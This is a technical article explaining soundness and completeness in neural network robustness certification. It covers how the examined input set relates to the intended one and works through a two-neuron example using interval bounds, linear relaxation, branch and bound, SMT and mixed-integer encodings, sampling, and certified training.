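# Soundness and Completeness in Neural Network Certification

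## What sound and complete mean, and how they depend on the inputs examined

Neural network certification, often called verification, is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first showing this. Testing can find such changes but cannot rule them out. As the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out, infinitely many pictures lie within a small change of a given one, and even the finitely many that a computer can store are far too many to test.

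A certifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, analyzes the whole set at once, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it never fails to certify a true one. Both terms are relative to the input set examined, so a certificate from a sound certifier can still mislead someone who had other inputs in mind.

### Classifiers, margins and local robustness

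A classifier is a function f that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds constants, and applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

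The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest other score:

m(x) = f(x)_y − max over j ≠ y of f(x)_j

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the scores 2.0 for cat, 1.4 for dog and −0.3 for fox. The margin between cat and the highest other score is 0.6, and the network still labels the picture a cat after any change that keeps this margin positive.

A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives every input within distance ε of x₀ the same label as x₀. The shape of this set of inputs depends on how distance is measured. If ε limits the change to each pixel separately (the ℓ∞ norm), the set is a box around x₀; if it limits Euclidean distance, the set is a ball. The textbook's running example is a cat picture in which each pixel may become brighter or darker by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

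Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, restate local robustness as the problem of finding the smallest margin in the ball. If it is positive, the classifier is robust at x₀. If some point in the ball has a negative margin, that point is an adversarial example, an input close to x₀ that the network mislabels. Li and colleagues exclude the boundary of the ball and require a strictly positive margin, whereas Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, include the boundary and count a tie between two classes as safe. The difference rarely matters in practice, but a proof covers only the exact definition it uses.

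Local robustness is one case of a more general claim, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) writes as an implication: if the input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. For robustness, X is the ball and Y is the set of score lists in which the correct class wins. For a network that steers a machine, Y might be the set of safe commands.

### The two guarantees

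Let S be the input set that a certifier examines and P the property.

- **Sound:** if the certifier answers "holds" on S, then P is true at every point of S.
- **Complete:** if P is true at every point of S, then the certifier answers "holds" on S.

Either guarantee is trivial to achieve alone. A procedure that always answers "unknown" is sound because it never certifies anything, and one that always answers "holds" is complete. But only a sound procedure can give proofs, so nearly all of the field requires soundness and is willing to trade completeness for speed.

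Deciding whether the smallest margin is positive is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the exact methods that Li and colleagues list can take time exponential in the number of neurons. A faster procedure computes a provable lower bound L on the smallest margin. If L is positive, so is the smallest margin, and "holds" is correct. If L is −0.2, the true minimum could be −0.1 or +0.3, so the procedure has to answer "unknown".

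Such lower bounds often come from a linear relaxation, which replaces a nonlinear function with straight-line upper and lower bounds. For a ReLU whose input may be negative or positive, *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) draws the tightest such bounds as a triangle around the function's bent graph. If the bounds are too loose for the certifier to decide a problem, branch and bound can split it into smaller problems until the certifier can decide each one, though the computation required may grow exponentially with the number of splits.

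How much a certifier loses by being incomplete depends on the network, but some limits hold however well the certifier is engineered. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method could. Mirman and colleagues proved a sharper limit for interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. For a certain data set of three points on a line, interval arithmetic cannot prove all the required robustness claims for any feed-forward ReLU network, even though a network with one hidden layer can satisfy them all.

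A complete method always reaches a definite answer only "given sufficient time", a condition stated in both *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) and Sidibomma's *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026). If a complete certifier hits a one-hour limit before finishing, it has to return "unknown". Liu and colleagues therefore list termination as a separate requirement. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) describe the practical choice as giving up soundness, completeness, or finishing in reasonable time. They found that most recent tools give up completeness.

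Researchers usually summarise a network's performance by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that the certifier proves robust. If the certifier is sound, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs on which the network is correct and robust, because the certifier may raise false alarms on robust inputs. The share that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss perturbations that would change the classification, so the true share lies between the two.

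### Where definitions of completeness differ

Liu and colleagues define completeness in two ways. Their introduction uses the definition above, that the algorithm correctly reports that the property holds whenever it does. Their technical section instead requires that the solver never answer "unknown" and that the property fail whenever the solver answers "violated". Szász and colleagues require only that the certifier return "true" for every property that holds.

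These definitions differ less than they seem to. The procedure that always answers "holds" is complete under both. It certifies every true property, as the definition of Szász and colleagues requires, and it meets both of Liu and colleagues' conditions because it never answers "unknown" or "violated". Under either definition, only soundness rules it out. The definitions disagree about a procedure that answers "holds" for every true property and "unknown" for every false one, which is complete by Szász and colleagues' definition but not by Liu and colleagues'. Even this difference matters little, because "unknown" from this procedure can only mean that the property fails, so a user who knows how it works lacks only a counterexample.

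Szász and colleagues give a less artificial example of completeness without soundness. A heuristic attack searches the set for a mislabelled input and returns "true" if it finds none. If the property is true, there is no such input to find, so the search always certifies it. They add that the search must run the network as deployed. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, would call the same search "unsound". They sort algorithms into three classes: unsound ones can only prove some false properties false, incomplete ones can only prove some true properties true, and complete ones can prove every true property true and every false property false. In that scheme "complete" already includes soundness, so "complete but unsound" would be a contradiction.

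Li and colleagues include soundness in their definition of verification. A verification algorithm must not certify any input that has an adversarial example within the radius, either always or with a stated probability such as 99.9%. Their algorithms output only "verified" or "not verified", so "not verified" covers both "violated" and "unknown". Verification is complete when "not verified" guarantees that an adversarial example exists. For a deterministic algorithm, this is the contrapositive of the definition given by Szász and colleagues.

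Authors also disagree about whether a wrong "violated" answer makes a solver unsound or only incomplete. Liu and colleagues describe a solver that computes an over-approximation of the network's outputs, meaning a set that contains every true output and possibly more. If this set extends outside the permitted region while the true outputs all stay inside, the solver wrongly answers "violated". Liu and colleagues consider this solver sound but incomplete. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), by contrast, a sound algorithm produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, so a wrong "violated" answer makes it unsound. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early solver for ReLU networks, also uses the term this way, following logic. Soundness requires both verdicts to be right, and completeness requires that some derivation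 always reach a verdict. Solvers of this type look for an input that breaks the property, so "satisfiable" means that the property is violated and "unsatisfiable" means that it holds.

Several further variants are in circulation:

- *Sciduction* (2012), which concerns verification in general, calls a verifier complete if it outputs "NO" whenever the property fails. Read literally, this makes a verifier that outputs "NO" to everything both sound and complete.
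- *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) proves a weaker guarantee, δ-completeness. When the algorithm fails to verify a property, it returns a point whose margin is at most a small number δ. The network may still label that point correctly, if only just.
- *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls a verifier complete if it can compute exact bounds on the network's outputs.

Requiring exact bounds on each score is stricter than completeness in one way, but those bounds may not show whether the label can change. Suppose a network outputs two scores, x for the correct class and x − 0.1 for the other, where x runs from 0 to 1. The exact ranges are 0 to 1 and −0.1 to 0.9. They overlap almost entirely, so they can't rule out a label change, even though the correct class always leads by 0.1. Szász and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a last layer that subtracts the scores from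 one another, and Bunel and colleagues do much the same. Exact bounds on those differences show whether the label can change.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are the least reliable. *FAME* (2026) describes soundness as "No False Positives", while Meng and colleagues write in their survey that a sound verification prevents false negatives. These mean the same thing because a positive is a certificate in *FAME* but a failed proof, or alarm, in the survey.

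From here on, "sound" and "complete" have the meanings in the two bullet points above, which agree with those of Szász and colleagues and of *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026). The terms "false certificate" and "false alarm" replace the positives and negatives. A false certificate is the answer "holds" when the property fails for at least one input the guarantee was meant to cover. A false alarm is the answer "violated" or "unknown" when the property holds for all of those inputs.

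### The intended set and the examined set

Those last two definitions refer to the inputs someone cares about (the intended set, T), whereas soundness and completeness refer to the inputs the certifier examines (the examined set, S). The guarantee a certificate gives for T depends on how the two sets relate.

If S contains all of T and a sound certifier returns "holds" for S, the property is true at every point of S and therefore at every point of T. Mirman and colleagues use this step to certify a ball by certifying any convenient shape that contains it.

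If S misses part of T, a sound certifier can be correct about S and still issue a certificate that is false for T. For example, suppose the box around the cat picture allows brightness changes of up to 0.1, but the user wants protection against a camera that shifts by one pixel. At a sharp edge, that shift can turn a nearly black pixel nearly white, a change close to 1. The shifted picture is then far outside the box, so a correct answer of "holds" for the box does not establish whether the property holds for the shifted picture.

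If S contains points that do not belong to T, the certifier may raise a false alarm, because its counterexample may lie outside T. Szász and colleagues note that a deployed network only receives inputs that its hardware can represent. A certifier that reasons over all real numbers in a box may return a counterexample that falls between two representable pixel values, which no actual image could trigger. Where membership in T is easy to check, the user can test whether the counterexample belongs to T. If it does, the property fails on T; if it does not, the question remains open, because T may still contain another counterexample. When the property holds on T but fails elsewhere in S, even a sound and complete certifier must decline to certify, and only a tighter set will remove the false alarm.

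If S equals T and the certifier is sound and complete, an answer of "holds" means that the property is true on T, and any other answer means that it fails there.

| | Sound and complete | Sound, not complete | Complete, not sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S equals T** | Every answer decides the question for T | "Holds" is true for T; "unknown" may be a false alarm | "Holds" proves nothing; any other answer means P fails on T |
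| **S contains T and more** | "Holds" is true for T; a counterexample may lie outside T | "Holds" is true for T; false alarms can come from the set or from the certifier | "Holds" proves nothing; any other answer means P fails in S, perhaps outside T |
| **S is only a part of T** | "Holds" may be a false certificate; any other answer means P fails on T | "Holds" may be a false certificate; a genuine counterexample counts for T | "Holds" proves nothing; any other answer means P fails on T |

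The table shows that a property proved for a set also holds for its subsets, while a genuine counterexample in a subset is also a counterexample for the whole set. Over-approximations of T are therefore suited to proving a property, and under-approximations, which contain only points of T but may miss some, are suited to refuting it. An examined set that misses some of T and also contains points outside it can lead to both kinds of error.

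All of this assumes that S can be compared with T, which requires an exact definition of each. A box around a photograph has an exact definition, but "every picture this camera might take on approach to a runway" does not, so nobody can prove that S contains it. Meng and colleagues raise a related problem with the radius of the ball. If it is very small, the result may not reflect how robust the network is, and if it is very large, the ball includes pictures that should get a different label.

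### Chained steps

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a typical certifier, which starts with a simple shape that contains the input set, pushes the shape through the network layer by layer, and checks whether the final shape lies inside the permitted region of outputs. Müller and colleagues call a step in this process sound if the set it returns contains every output that the real layer can produce from the set it took in.

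If each step's output set contains every value the step can produce from its input set, then the chain's final set contains every true output. Suppose the network f applies f₁, f₂, …, fₙ in order, A₀ contains the input set S, and each Aᵢ contains everything that fᵢ produces from Aᵢ₋₁. For any x in S, the true value starts in A₀ and each fᵢ takes it from Aᵢ₋₁ into Aᵢ, so f(x) lies in Aₙ.

If Aₙ lies inside the permitted region, the certifier may answer "holds". The input-set rule is the first link of the same chain, since the conclusion covers the intended set T only if A₀ contains T. This structure lets people check each type of step once, in isolation, and then combine as many steps as they like. The ProveSound procedure in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) automates this checking. It proves individual steps sound or finds bugs in them, and its conclusions cover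 networks with any number of layers.

Completeness does not carry over from individual steps to the whole computation in this way. The textbook's example is a network that computes x + (−x), which is always zero. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives −x its exact range, −1 to 0, and adds the two ranges as tightly as they allow, but the result is −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic ignores that the two terms move together, so it cannot certify a true claim such as "the output stays below 0.5". According to *Fast and Complete* (2020), branch and bound can also be incomplete, even when it goes through every possible subproblem with a sound bounding method, though earlier work usually assumed it was complete.

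The chain rule establishes that a pipeline is sound if every component is sound. People often summarise it as "a pipeline is sound only if every component is sound", which is good practical advice but is the converse of what the proof shows. If one step can drop points, its output set may be missing a value that the network really produces. The soundness of later steps doesn't cover values missing from their input, so the proof fails at that step and no longer justifies a result of "holds".

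A certifier's answer that a property holds may still be true even if one of its steps can drop possible values. Any dropped values might all have satisfied the property, or the step might have dropped nothing on this particular input. The pipeline as a whole could even be sound, for example if one step loses at most 0.001 at the edge of a range and a later step always pads the range by more than that loss can have grown to. But until someone proves that the padding makes up for the loss, the certifier's answers should be treated as test results rather than proofs.

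The chain rule covers a single function that a network computes in steps. Sidibomma proposes running several certifiers on the same network and accepting the first "holds". This is safe if every certifier is sound for the same set of inputs and the same property, because one valid proof is enough, but an unsound certifier can return a false "holds". Neither argument extends to systems that combine several classifiers and use one classifier's certificate as a guarantee for the whole system. In such systems, the combined certificate can be false even when every part is sound.

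## A two-neuron network certified by intervals, linear bounds, splitting and sampling

A network with two neurons is enough to show these rules at work, and it is small enough that a reader can check every number by hand. It has one input x, which runs from −1 to 1, and its margin is

m(x) = c + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5)

The constant c moves the whole curve up or down. We first set c to 0.6. Up to x = −0.5, both neurons output zero, so the margin is 0.6. Between −0.5 and 0, only the second neuron is active, and the margin falls as 0.1 − x to 0.1. From x = 0, both neurons are active, and the margin rises as 0.1 + x to 1.1 at x = 1. The smallest margin is therefore 0.1, so the property "the margin is positive on [−1, 1]" holds, and a complete certifier must return "holds".

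### Interval bounds

Call the outputs of the two neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x + 0.5). On [−1, 1], a runs from 0 to 1 and b runs from 0 to 1.5. To bound a weighted sum from below, interval arithmetic takes the lowest value of every term with a positive weight and the highest value of every term with a negative weight:

m ≥ 0.6 + 2·0 − 1.5 = −0.9

The bound is negative, so the certifier answers "unknown".

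Both neurons' intervals are exact, but combining them loses precision, as it does for x + (−x). A margin of −0.9 would need a = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, and b = 1.5, which requires x = 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x, so it includes this impossible pair.

In return, it takes very little computation. Li and colleagues count four matrix-vector products per layer, about as much work as running the network a few times.

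### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps the connection to x. If the input v of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the triangle relaxation encloses the neuron's output with three lines:

ReLU(v) ≥ 0, ReLU(v) ≥ v, ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

For the second neuron v = x + 0.5, so l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, and the upper line becomes b ≤ 0.75(x + 1). The first neuron has a positive weight, so only its lower lines matter. Together they give

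m(x) ≥ 0.6 + 2·max(0, x) − 0.75(x + 1)

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0, where it equals −0.15. This is much closer than −0.9 to the true minimum of 0.1, but the answer is still "unknown". At x = 0 the second neuron outputs 0.5, while the upper line gives 0.75, and this difference of 0.25 accounts for the whole gap between −0.15 and 0.1.

Using both lower lines at once generally means solving a linear program, which optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints. Li and colleagues report that this took hours to days for a single picture on a typical network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Faster methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN therefore keep only one lower line per neuron, often with slope 0 or 1. Here, the bound drops back to −0.9 with slope 0 and to −1.4 with slope 1, which is worse than plain intervals. Any slope between 0 and 1 is also valid,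 and a slope of 0.375 makes the terms in x cancel and brings the bound back to −0.15.

No choice of slope raises the lower bound above −0.15, because the triangle is already the tightest convex shape around a single ReLU. Enclosing both neurons together gives a tighter bound. The possible triples (x, a, b) form a bent line in three dimensions, and a linear expression has the same minimum over the tightest convex shape around that line as over the line itself. The joint bound is therefore exactly 0.1, which proves the property in one step. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that joint relaxation can give exact bounds for every piecewise-linear function of one input, if a suitable network with one hidden layer computes it. But the tightest joint shape can need exponentially many constraints, so practical tools enclose only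 a few neurons at a time.

### Splitting the problem

The other way forward is to split the input range at x = 0. On the left half, the first neuron always outputs 0, and the second has an input between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives the upper line b ≤ 0.5(x + 1). The margin is then at least 0.1. On the right half, both neurons are linear, with a = x and b = x + 0.5, so the linear bound equals the margin exactly. It is 0.1 + x, which is also at least 0.1. Linear relaxation therefore proves the property on both halves, and so on all of [−1, 1].

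Interval arithmetic proves the left half but not the right one. There a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0.5 and 1.5, so the bound is again 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9. On a piece [l, u] of the right half the interval bound works out as 0.1 + 2l − u, which is positive only if the piece is short enough compared with its distance from zero. Cutting at 0.09, 0.27 and 0.63 is sufficient:

| Piece | True minimum | Interval bound | Linear bound |
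|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.15 |
| [−1, 0] | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| [0, 1] | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| [0, 0.09] | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| [0.09, 0.27] | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| [0.27, 0.63] | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| [0.63, 1] | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

A program would not have these cut points in advance. Some certifiers instead halve the range, a method Liu and colleagues call interval refinement. On the right half, this gives five pieces, with cuts at 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2.

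Branch and bound automates this procedure. It computes a lower bound on the smallest margin over the input set. If the bound is positive, the set is certified. Otherwise, the algorithm searches for a real violation, and if it finds none, it splits the set and repeats these steps on each part. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out that running the network on any input gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, so even a crude search for bad inputs is useful. In the example, running the network at x = 0 gives 0.1, and the linear bounds on the two halves are also 0.1, so one split establishes that the minimum is exactly 0.1.

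The split can divide the input range or the behaviour of a neuron. When it divides a neuron's behaviour, one branch assumes that the neuron's input is negative and the other that it is not, so the neuron is linear within each branch. The two kinds of split can coincide when the network has one input, as they do at x = 0, but they are very different for images with thousands of pixels, because halving the range of each of n pixels produces 2^n boxes. Bunel and colleagues report that splitting on neurons let them handle image networks with many inputs on which earlier methods often failed.

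Splitting on neurons is complete only if the bounds become exact once no neuron is left to split. Li and colleagues ensure this by solving a linear program at that point, which is exact because every remaining constraint is linear. Interval arithmetic does not guarantee exact bounds. On [0, 1], both neurons are already linear, so neither can be split, but the interval bound is still −0.9.

Halving the input range can also fail when the smallest margin is exactly zero, as it is for c = 0.5. If a tie counts as safe, the property holds, but the interval bound on any piece [0, u] is −u. This is negative however small u is, so the halving never ends. Linear relaxation gives a bound of exactly 0 on both halves, so it finishes after one split.

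*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) traces the algorithm on a small network that violates its property. The first bound is −2.1, and the relaxation produces a candidate counterexample. The certifier runs the real network on that input and finds that the property holds, so it splits the problem in two. Both halves also produce false counterexamples, so it splits each of them again. Of the four resulting parts, it proves two, gets another false counterexample in the third, and finds a real one in the fourth, so it reports that the property is violated.

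The order of the search matters in such a case. Zhang and colleagues' tool first visits the parts that look most likely to contain a violation, judging by how bad the bound is and how many splits led to it. It avoids two visits in the small example and was up to 80 times faster than existing tools on CIFAR-10 problems. Most of the gain is on properties that fail, because proving a property that holds requires the certifier to finish every part, whatever the order.

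### SMT and mixed-integer methods

Two other families of exact methods hand the search for a violating input to a general-purpose solver.

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic conditions has a solution. It treats each ReLU as a choice: either the neuron's input is negative and its output is zero, or its input is at least zero and output equals input. Two neurons give four combinations. With c = 0.6 the solver asks in each whether the margin can be zero or less:

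- If both neurons are inactive, the margin is 0.6, so there is no violation.
- If only the second is active, the margin is 0.1 − x. A violation would need x ≥ 0.1, but x is negative here.
- If only the first is active, x has to be at least 0 and also below −0.5, which is impossible.
- If both are active, the margin is 0.1 + x. A violation would need x ≤ −0.1, but x is at least 0 here.

None of the four has a solution, so the property holds. *Reluplex* extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by repairing ReLU conditions that the current solution breaks. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs don't succeed easily, so it avoids working through all the combinations from the start.

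A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with a variable z that has to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the standard encoding, which for the second neuron reads

x + 0.5 = b − s, b ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, b ≤ 1.5(1 − z), s ≤ 0.5z

If z = 0, then s must be 0, so b = x + 0.5 and the neuron is active. If z = 1, then b = 0 and the neuron is inactive. Solvers usually begin by letting z take fractional values. Eliminating z and s from the constraints then gives b ≤ 0.75(x + 1), which is the upper line of the triangle. So the solver starts from the linear relaxation, with its bound of −0.15, and then branches on z. This is branch and bound again. Bunel and colleagues derive their family of algorithms from the mixed-integer formulation and show that the family includes earlier certifiers as special cases.

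The constants 1.5 and 0.5 in the encoding are bounds on the neuron's input, and the proof depends on them. If someone entered 1 instead of 1.5, no z would satisfy the constraints for any x above 0.5. The solver would then search only [−1, 0.5], without warning that it had left out the rest.

The methods can handle networks of very different sizes. According to Li and colleagues' survey, SMT solvers can handle networks with hundreds of neurons, while branch and bound can handle about 10,000 neurons in ordinary networks and about 100,000 in networks trained to be easy to certify. These figures are several years old, but the gap between ordinary and specially trained networks matters for what follows.

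### Why exact certification is hard

Two neurons allow four combinations of active and inactive states, but forty allow about a trillion. Good bounds rule out most of these combinations without a search. Whether any method can always avoid exponential growth in computation is a question for complexity theory.

Sälzer and Lange study the problem of deciding whether a network maps some input in one given set to an output in another. If the second set contains the forbidden outputs, such an input violates the property. The problem is NP-complete. It is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs, because a proof only has to state which neurons are active. A linear program can then find a suitable input, or show that there is none, in polynomial time.

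The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. The 3SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a formula, where a clause has a form such as "A or B or not C". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables. Two neurons per variable compute the distance of its input from ½, and these distances add up to n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. One more neuron per clause lowers the total unless at least one term in the clause is true. The output can therefore reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a certifier that proves the output stays below n/2 also proves that the formula has no solution.

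*Reluplex* contained an earlier proof of NP-completeness, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of it. One half relied on guessing a violating input without showing that a short enough one exists. The other used a small network component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but the component accepts every value in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired both gaps, so the NP-completeness result still holds.

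The problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, as in the construction above, and even when all weights and constants come from a set of three values. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Networks with one input and one hidden layer are also easier to certify, because n neurons bend the function in at most n places, so a certifier only has to check at most n + 1 straight pieces.

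The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists, and "holds" means that none does. A violation has a short proof, the input itself, but nobody knows whether "holds" always has one. NP-completeness implies that a polynomial-time certifier that was both sound and complete would make P = NP, which most researchers think is false. It doesn't prove that certification takes exponential time, and it concerns only the worst case, so many practical networks may be much easier to certify.

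A complete certifier therefore needs a time limit in practice, and the limit makes it incomplete. Suppose a certifier applies linear relaxation and branch and bound to the example with c = 0.6. If it has time to compute only one bound, it gets −0.15 and must return "unknown". If it has time for three, it can bound the whole range and both halves, and it returns "holds". The same proof takes eleven bounds with interval arithmetic and repeated halving. The true properties that a time-limited certifier can prove depend on the computer and the time limit as well as the algorithm. The certifier remains sound as long as it returns "unknown" whenever it runs out of time.

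### Sampling and attacks

With c = 0.4, the whole curve drops by 0.2, so the smallest margin is −0.1 and the margin is negative for every x between −0.1 and 0.1.

A random input drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] has a 0.1 probability of landing in this network's bad region. Ten independent samples all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so roughly a third of such tests find no violation even though the property is false. Getting the chance of a miss below 1% takes 44 samples, but a tester can't calculate that number without already knowing the size of the bad region. If c were 0.4999, the region would take up one ten-thousandth of the range and ten samples would almost always miss it.

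Spacing the samples evenly doesn't solve the problem. Ten evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 include −0.111 and 0.111, which lie just to either side of the bad region, so this test misses it every time.

A typical attack on an image classifier searches more cleverly than random sampling by following the slope of the margin downhill. On this network, an attack that starts between −0.5 and 1 moves towards x = 0 and usually finds the violation, but one that starts below −0.5 doesn't move because the margin is flat there. Even an attack with a good start can fail if its steps are too long. For example, one that starts at 0.125 and always moves by 0.25 alternates between 0.125 and −0.125 and never lands in the bad region. Repeated attacks with varied starts and step sizes would almost certainly succeed on this network, and on a real network they are far better evidence than random samples. But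 it is still a mistake to treat a failed search as a proof, which Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) describe in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* as confusing the failure of a heuristic search with a statement about every input.

Individual runs of the network can be part of a proof if the proof also accounts for the inputs between them. With c = 0.6 again, the slope of the margin is always −1, 0 or 1, so the margin can't change by more than x does. The margin is 0.6 at x = −0.5, so it is at least 0.1 everywhere within 0.5 of that point, which covers [−1, 0]. The same holds at x = 0.5, which covers [0, 1]. Two runs therefore prove the property, given a proof that the slope never exceeds 1 in size. Such a bound on the slope is called a Lipschitz constant. Loose estimates of it are easier to compute but prove less. Adding up the sizes of the weights gives 3 instead of 1, and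 the two runs then guarantee only that the margin is at least 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9.

### Changing the examined set

Keep c = 0.4, and suppose that the certifier is sound and complete, so that any remaining error comes from the set.

If the intended set is [−1, 1] but the certifier examines only [0.2, 1], the smallest margin it finds is 0.1, at x = 0.2. It returns "holds", which is correct for [0.2, 1] but is a false certificate for [−1, 1], because the margin at x = 0 is −0.1.

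If instead the intended set is [0.2, 1] and the certifier examines [−1, 1], it may return x = 0 as a counterexample. This is a false alarm, because x = 0 lies outside the intended set and the property holds everywhere inside it. To get a proof, the user has to run the certifier again on [0.2, 1].

When c = 0.6 and the intended set is [−1, 1], a certificate for [−0.9, 1] proves the property only on [−0.9, 1]. The property also holds on the part left out, where the margin is 0.6, but a network that behaved identically on [−0.9, 1] and failed at x = −0.95 would receive the same certificate. Certifying [−1, −0.9] separately would complete the proof, because sound certificates for two sets prove the property on their union. Branch and bound relies on the same rule, so a program that left gaps between its pieces could issue false certificates even if it certified every piece correctly.

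### How far training can remove incompleteness

Incompleteness depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the certifier. With c = 0.6, the margin of the two-neuron network can also be written as

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5))

This network computes the same function as the original, but interval arithmetic now proves the property directly. The first ReLU and the outermost ReLU in the last term are both at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.1, which is its true minimum. The original network's interval bound was loose because the network subtracted one increasing quantity from another. The new network instead sums a nondecreasing part and a nonincreasing part. Its nested neurons follow a construction that Baader and colleagues use to prove that ReLU networks can compute any monotone piecewise-linear function of one input with exact interval bounds.

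Certified training looks for networks like this automatically. It minimises an upper bound on the worst error within each ball, computed with the certifier's own method, instead of the ordinary training error. According to Li and colleagues, networks trained with interval bounds are certifiable with those bounds almost as well as with the best linear relaxations. This training lowers accuracy. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60% for deterministic guarantees against changes of small Euclidean length, when ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. Earlier work that Leino cites showed that the classes lie far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist at the radii in use, so the gap isn't inherent in the data.

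In the experiments that Baader and colleagues review, training with plain intervals consistently produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations. Earlier researchers attributed this to tighter relaxations making the training objective harder to minimise. If they are right, part of the gap comes from current training methods and could shrink.

For any continuous function on a closed, bounded set and any error greater than zero, some ReLU network has interval bounds that match the function's true range on every box to within that error. Yet Mirman and colleagues proved that three points on a line are enough to make interval certification fail. The two results are compatible because the second requires proofs on every ball right up to the place where two classes meet. The margin has to shrink to zero there, so any fixed error eventually becomes too large. The theorem does not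 apply to applications that leave some distance between classes.

Networks with one hidden layer face a limit even with such a distance. Mirman and colleagues place points two units apart on a line, with alternating labels, and require interval proofs that each label holds within a radius α < 1 of its point. No network with one hidden layer can meet this requirement for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine or more when α is 0.5. Depth helps, as it did in the rewritten margin, whose nested neurons form a second hidden layer.

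Linear relaxations can be more precise than intervals for functions of one input, but their precision is limited for functions of two. The larger of two numbers is max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both run from 0 to 1, the maximum is never more than 1, but the triangle relaxation allows 1.5 at x = y = 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for the maximum makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box. The same is true of all looser methods that treat neurons one at a time. These methods can still give useful bounds, and a network whose margin is large enough can still be certifiable. The theorem doesn't apply to joint relaxation or to branch and bound.

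Leino's result concerns certifiers that compare the margin at a point with the Lipschitz constant, as in the proof from two runs above. Leino uses a weaker notion of completeness that suits training. For every decision boundary the allowed networks can produce, the certifier must be able to certify every robust point on at least one network with that boundary. Even this is impossible for ReLU networks if distance is Euclidean and there are two or more inputs. Where the boundary between two classes has a corner, the points at distance ε from it form a curve around the corner. But the margin of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so the edge of the certified region consists of straight segments and cannot follow the curve exactly.

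The loss grows with the number of inputs. Leino considers a corner where d perpendicular surfaces meet, and a cube of side ε next to it in which the certifier can't certify any point. In two dimensions, about 79% of the cube really is too close to the boundary. In ten dimensions only about 0.25% is, so nearly every refusal in the cube is a false alarm. Some of the uncertified points are √d times as far from the boundary as they need to be.

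A larger network can reduce this loss by approximating the curve with many short segments, but this requires extra neurons that serve only to make certification easier. If the network can compute curved functions, the limit disappears. Leino proves that Lipschitz certification is complete, in the weaker sense, for the class of all functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and therefore suggests replacing the ReLU with smooth activation functions. The proof shows that a suitable function exists for every such boundary, but not whether training would find it.

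## Rotated images: building a set that misses no input

A box of brightness changes describes rotation as badly as it described the one-pixel camera shift, because a pixel near an edge can go from black to white when the picture rotates by a few degrees. A box wide enough to hold every rotated version of the picture would have to allow almost any brightness at such pixels, so it would also contain a great many pictures that no rotation produces. A certifier for rotations needs an examined set that fits the rotated pictures more closely while still containing all of them.

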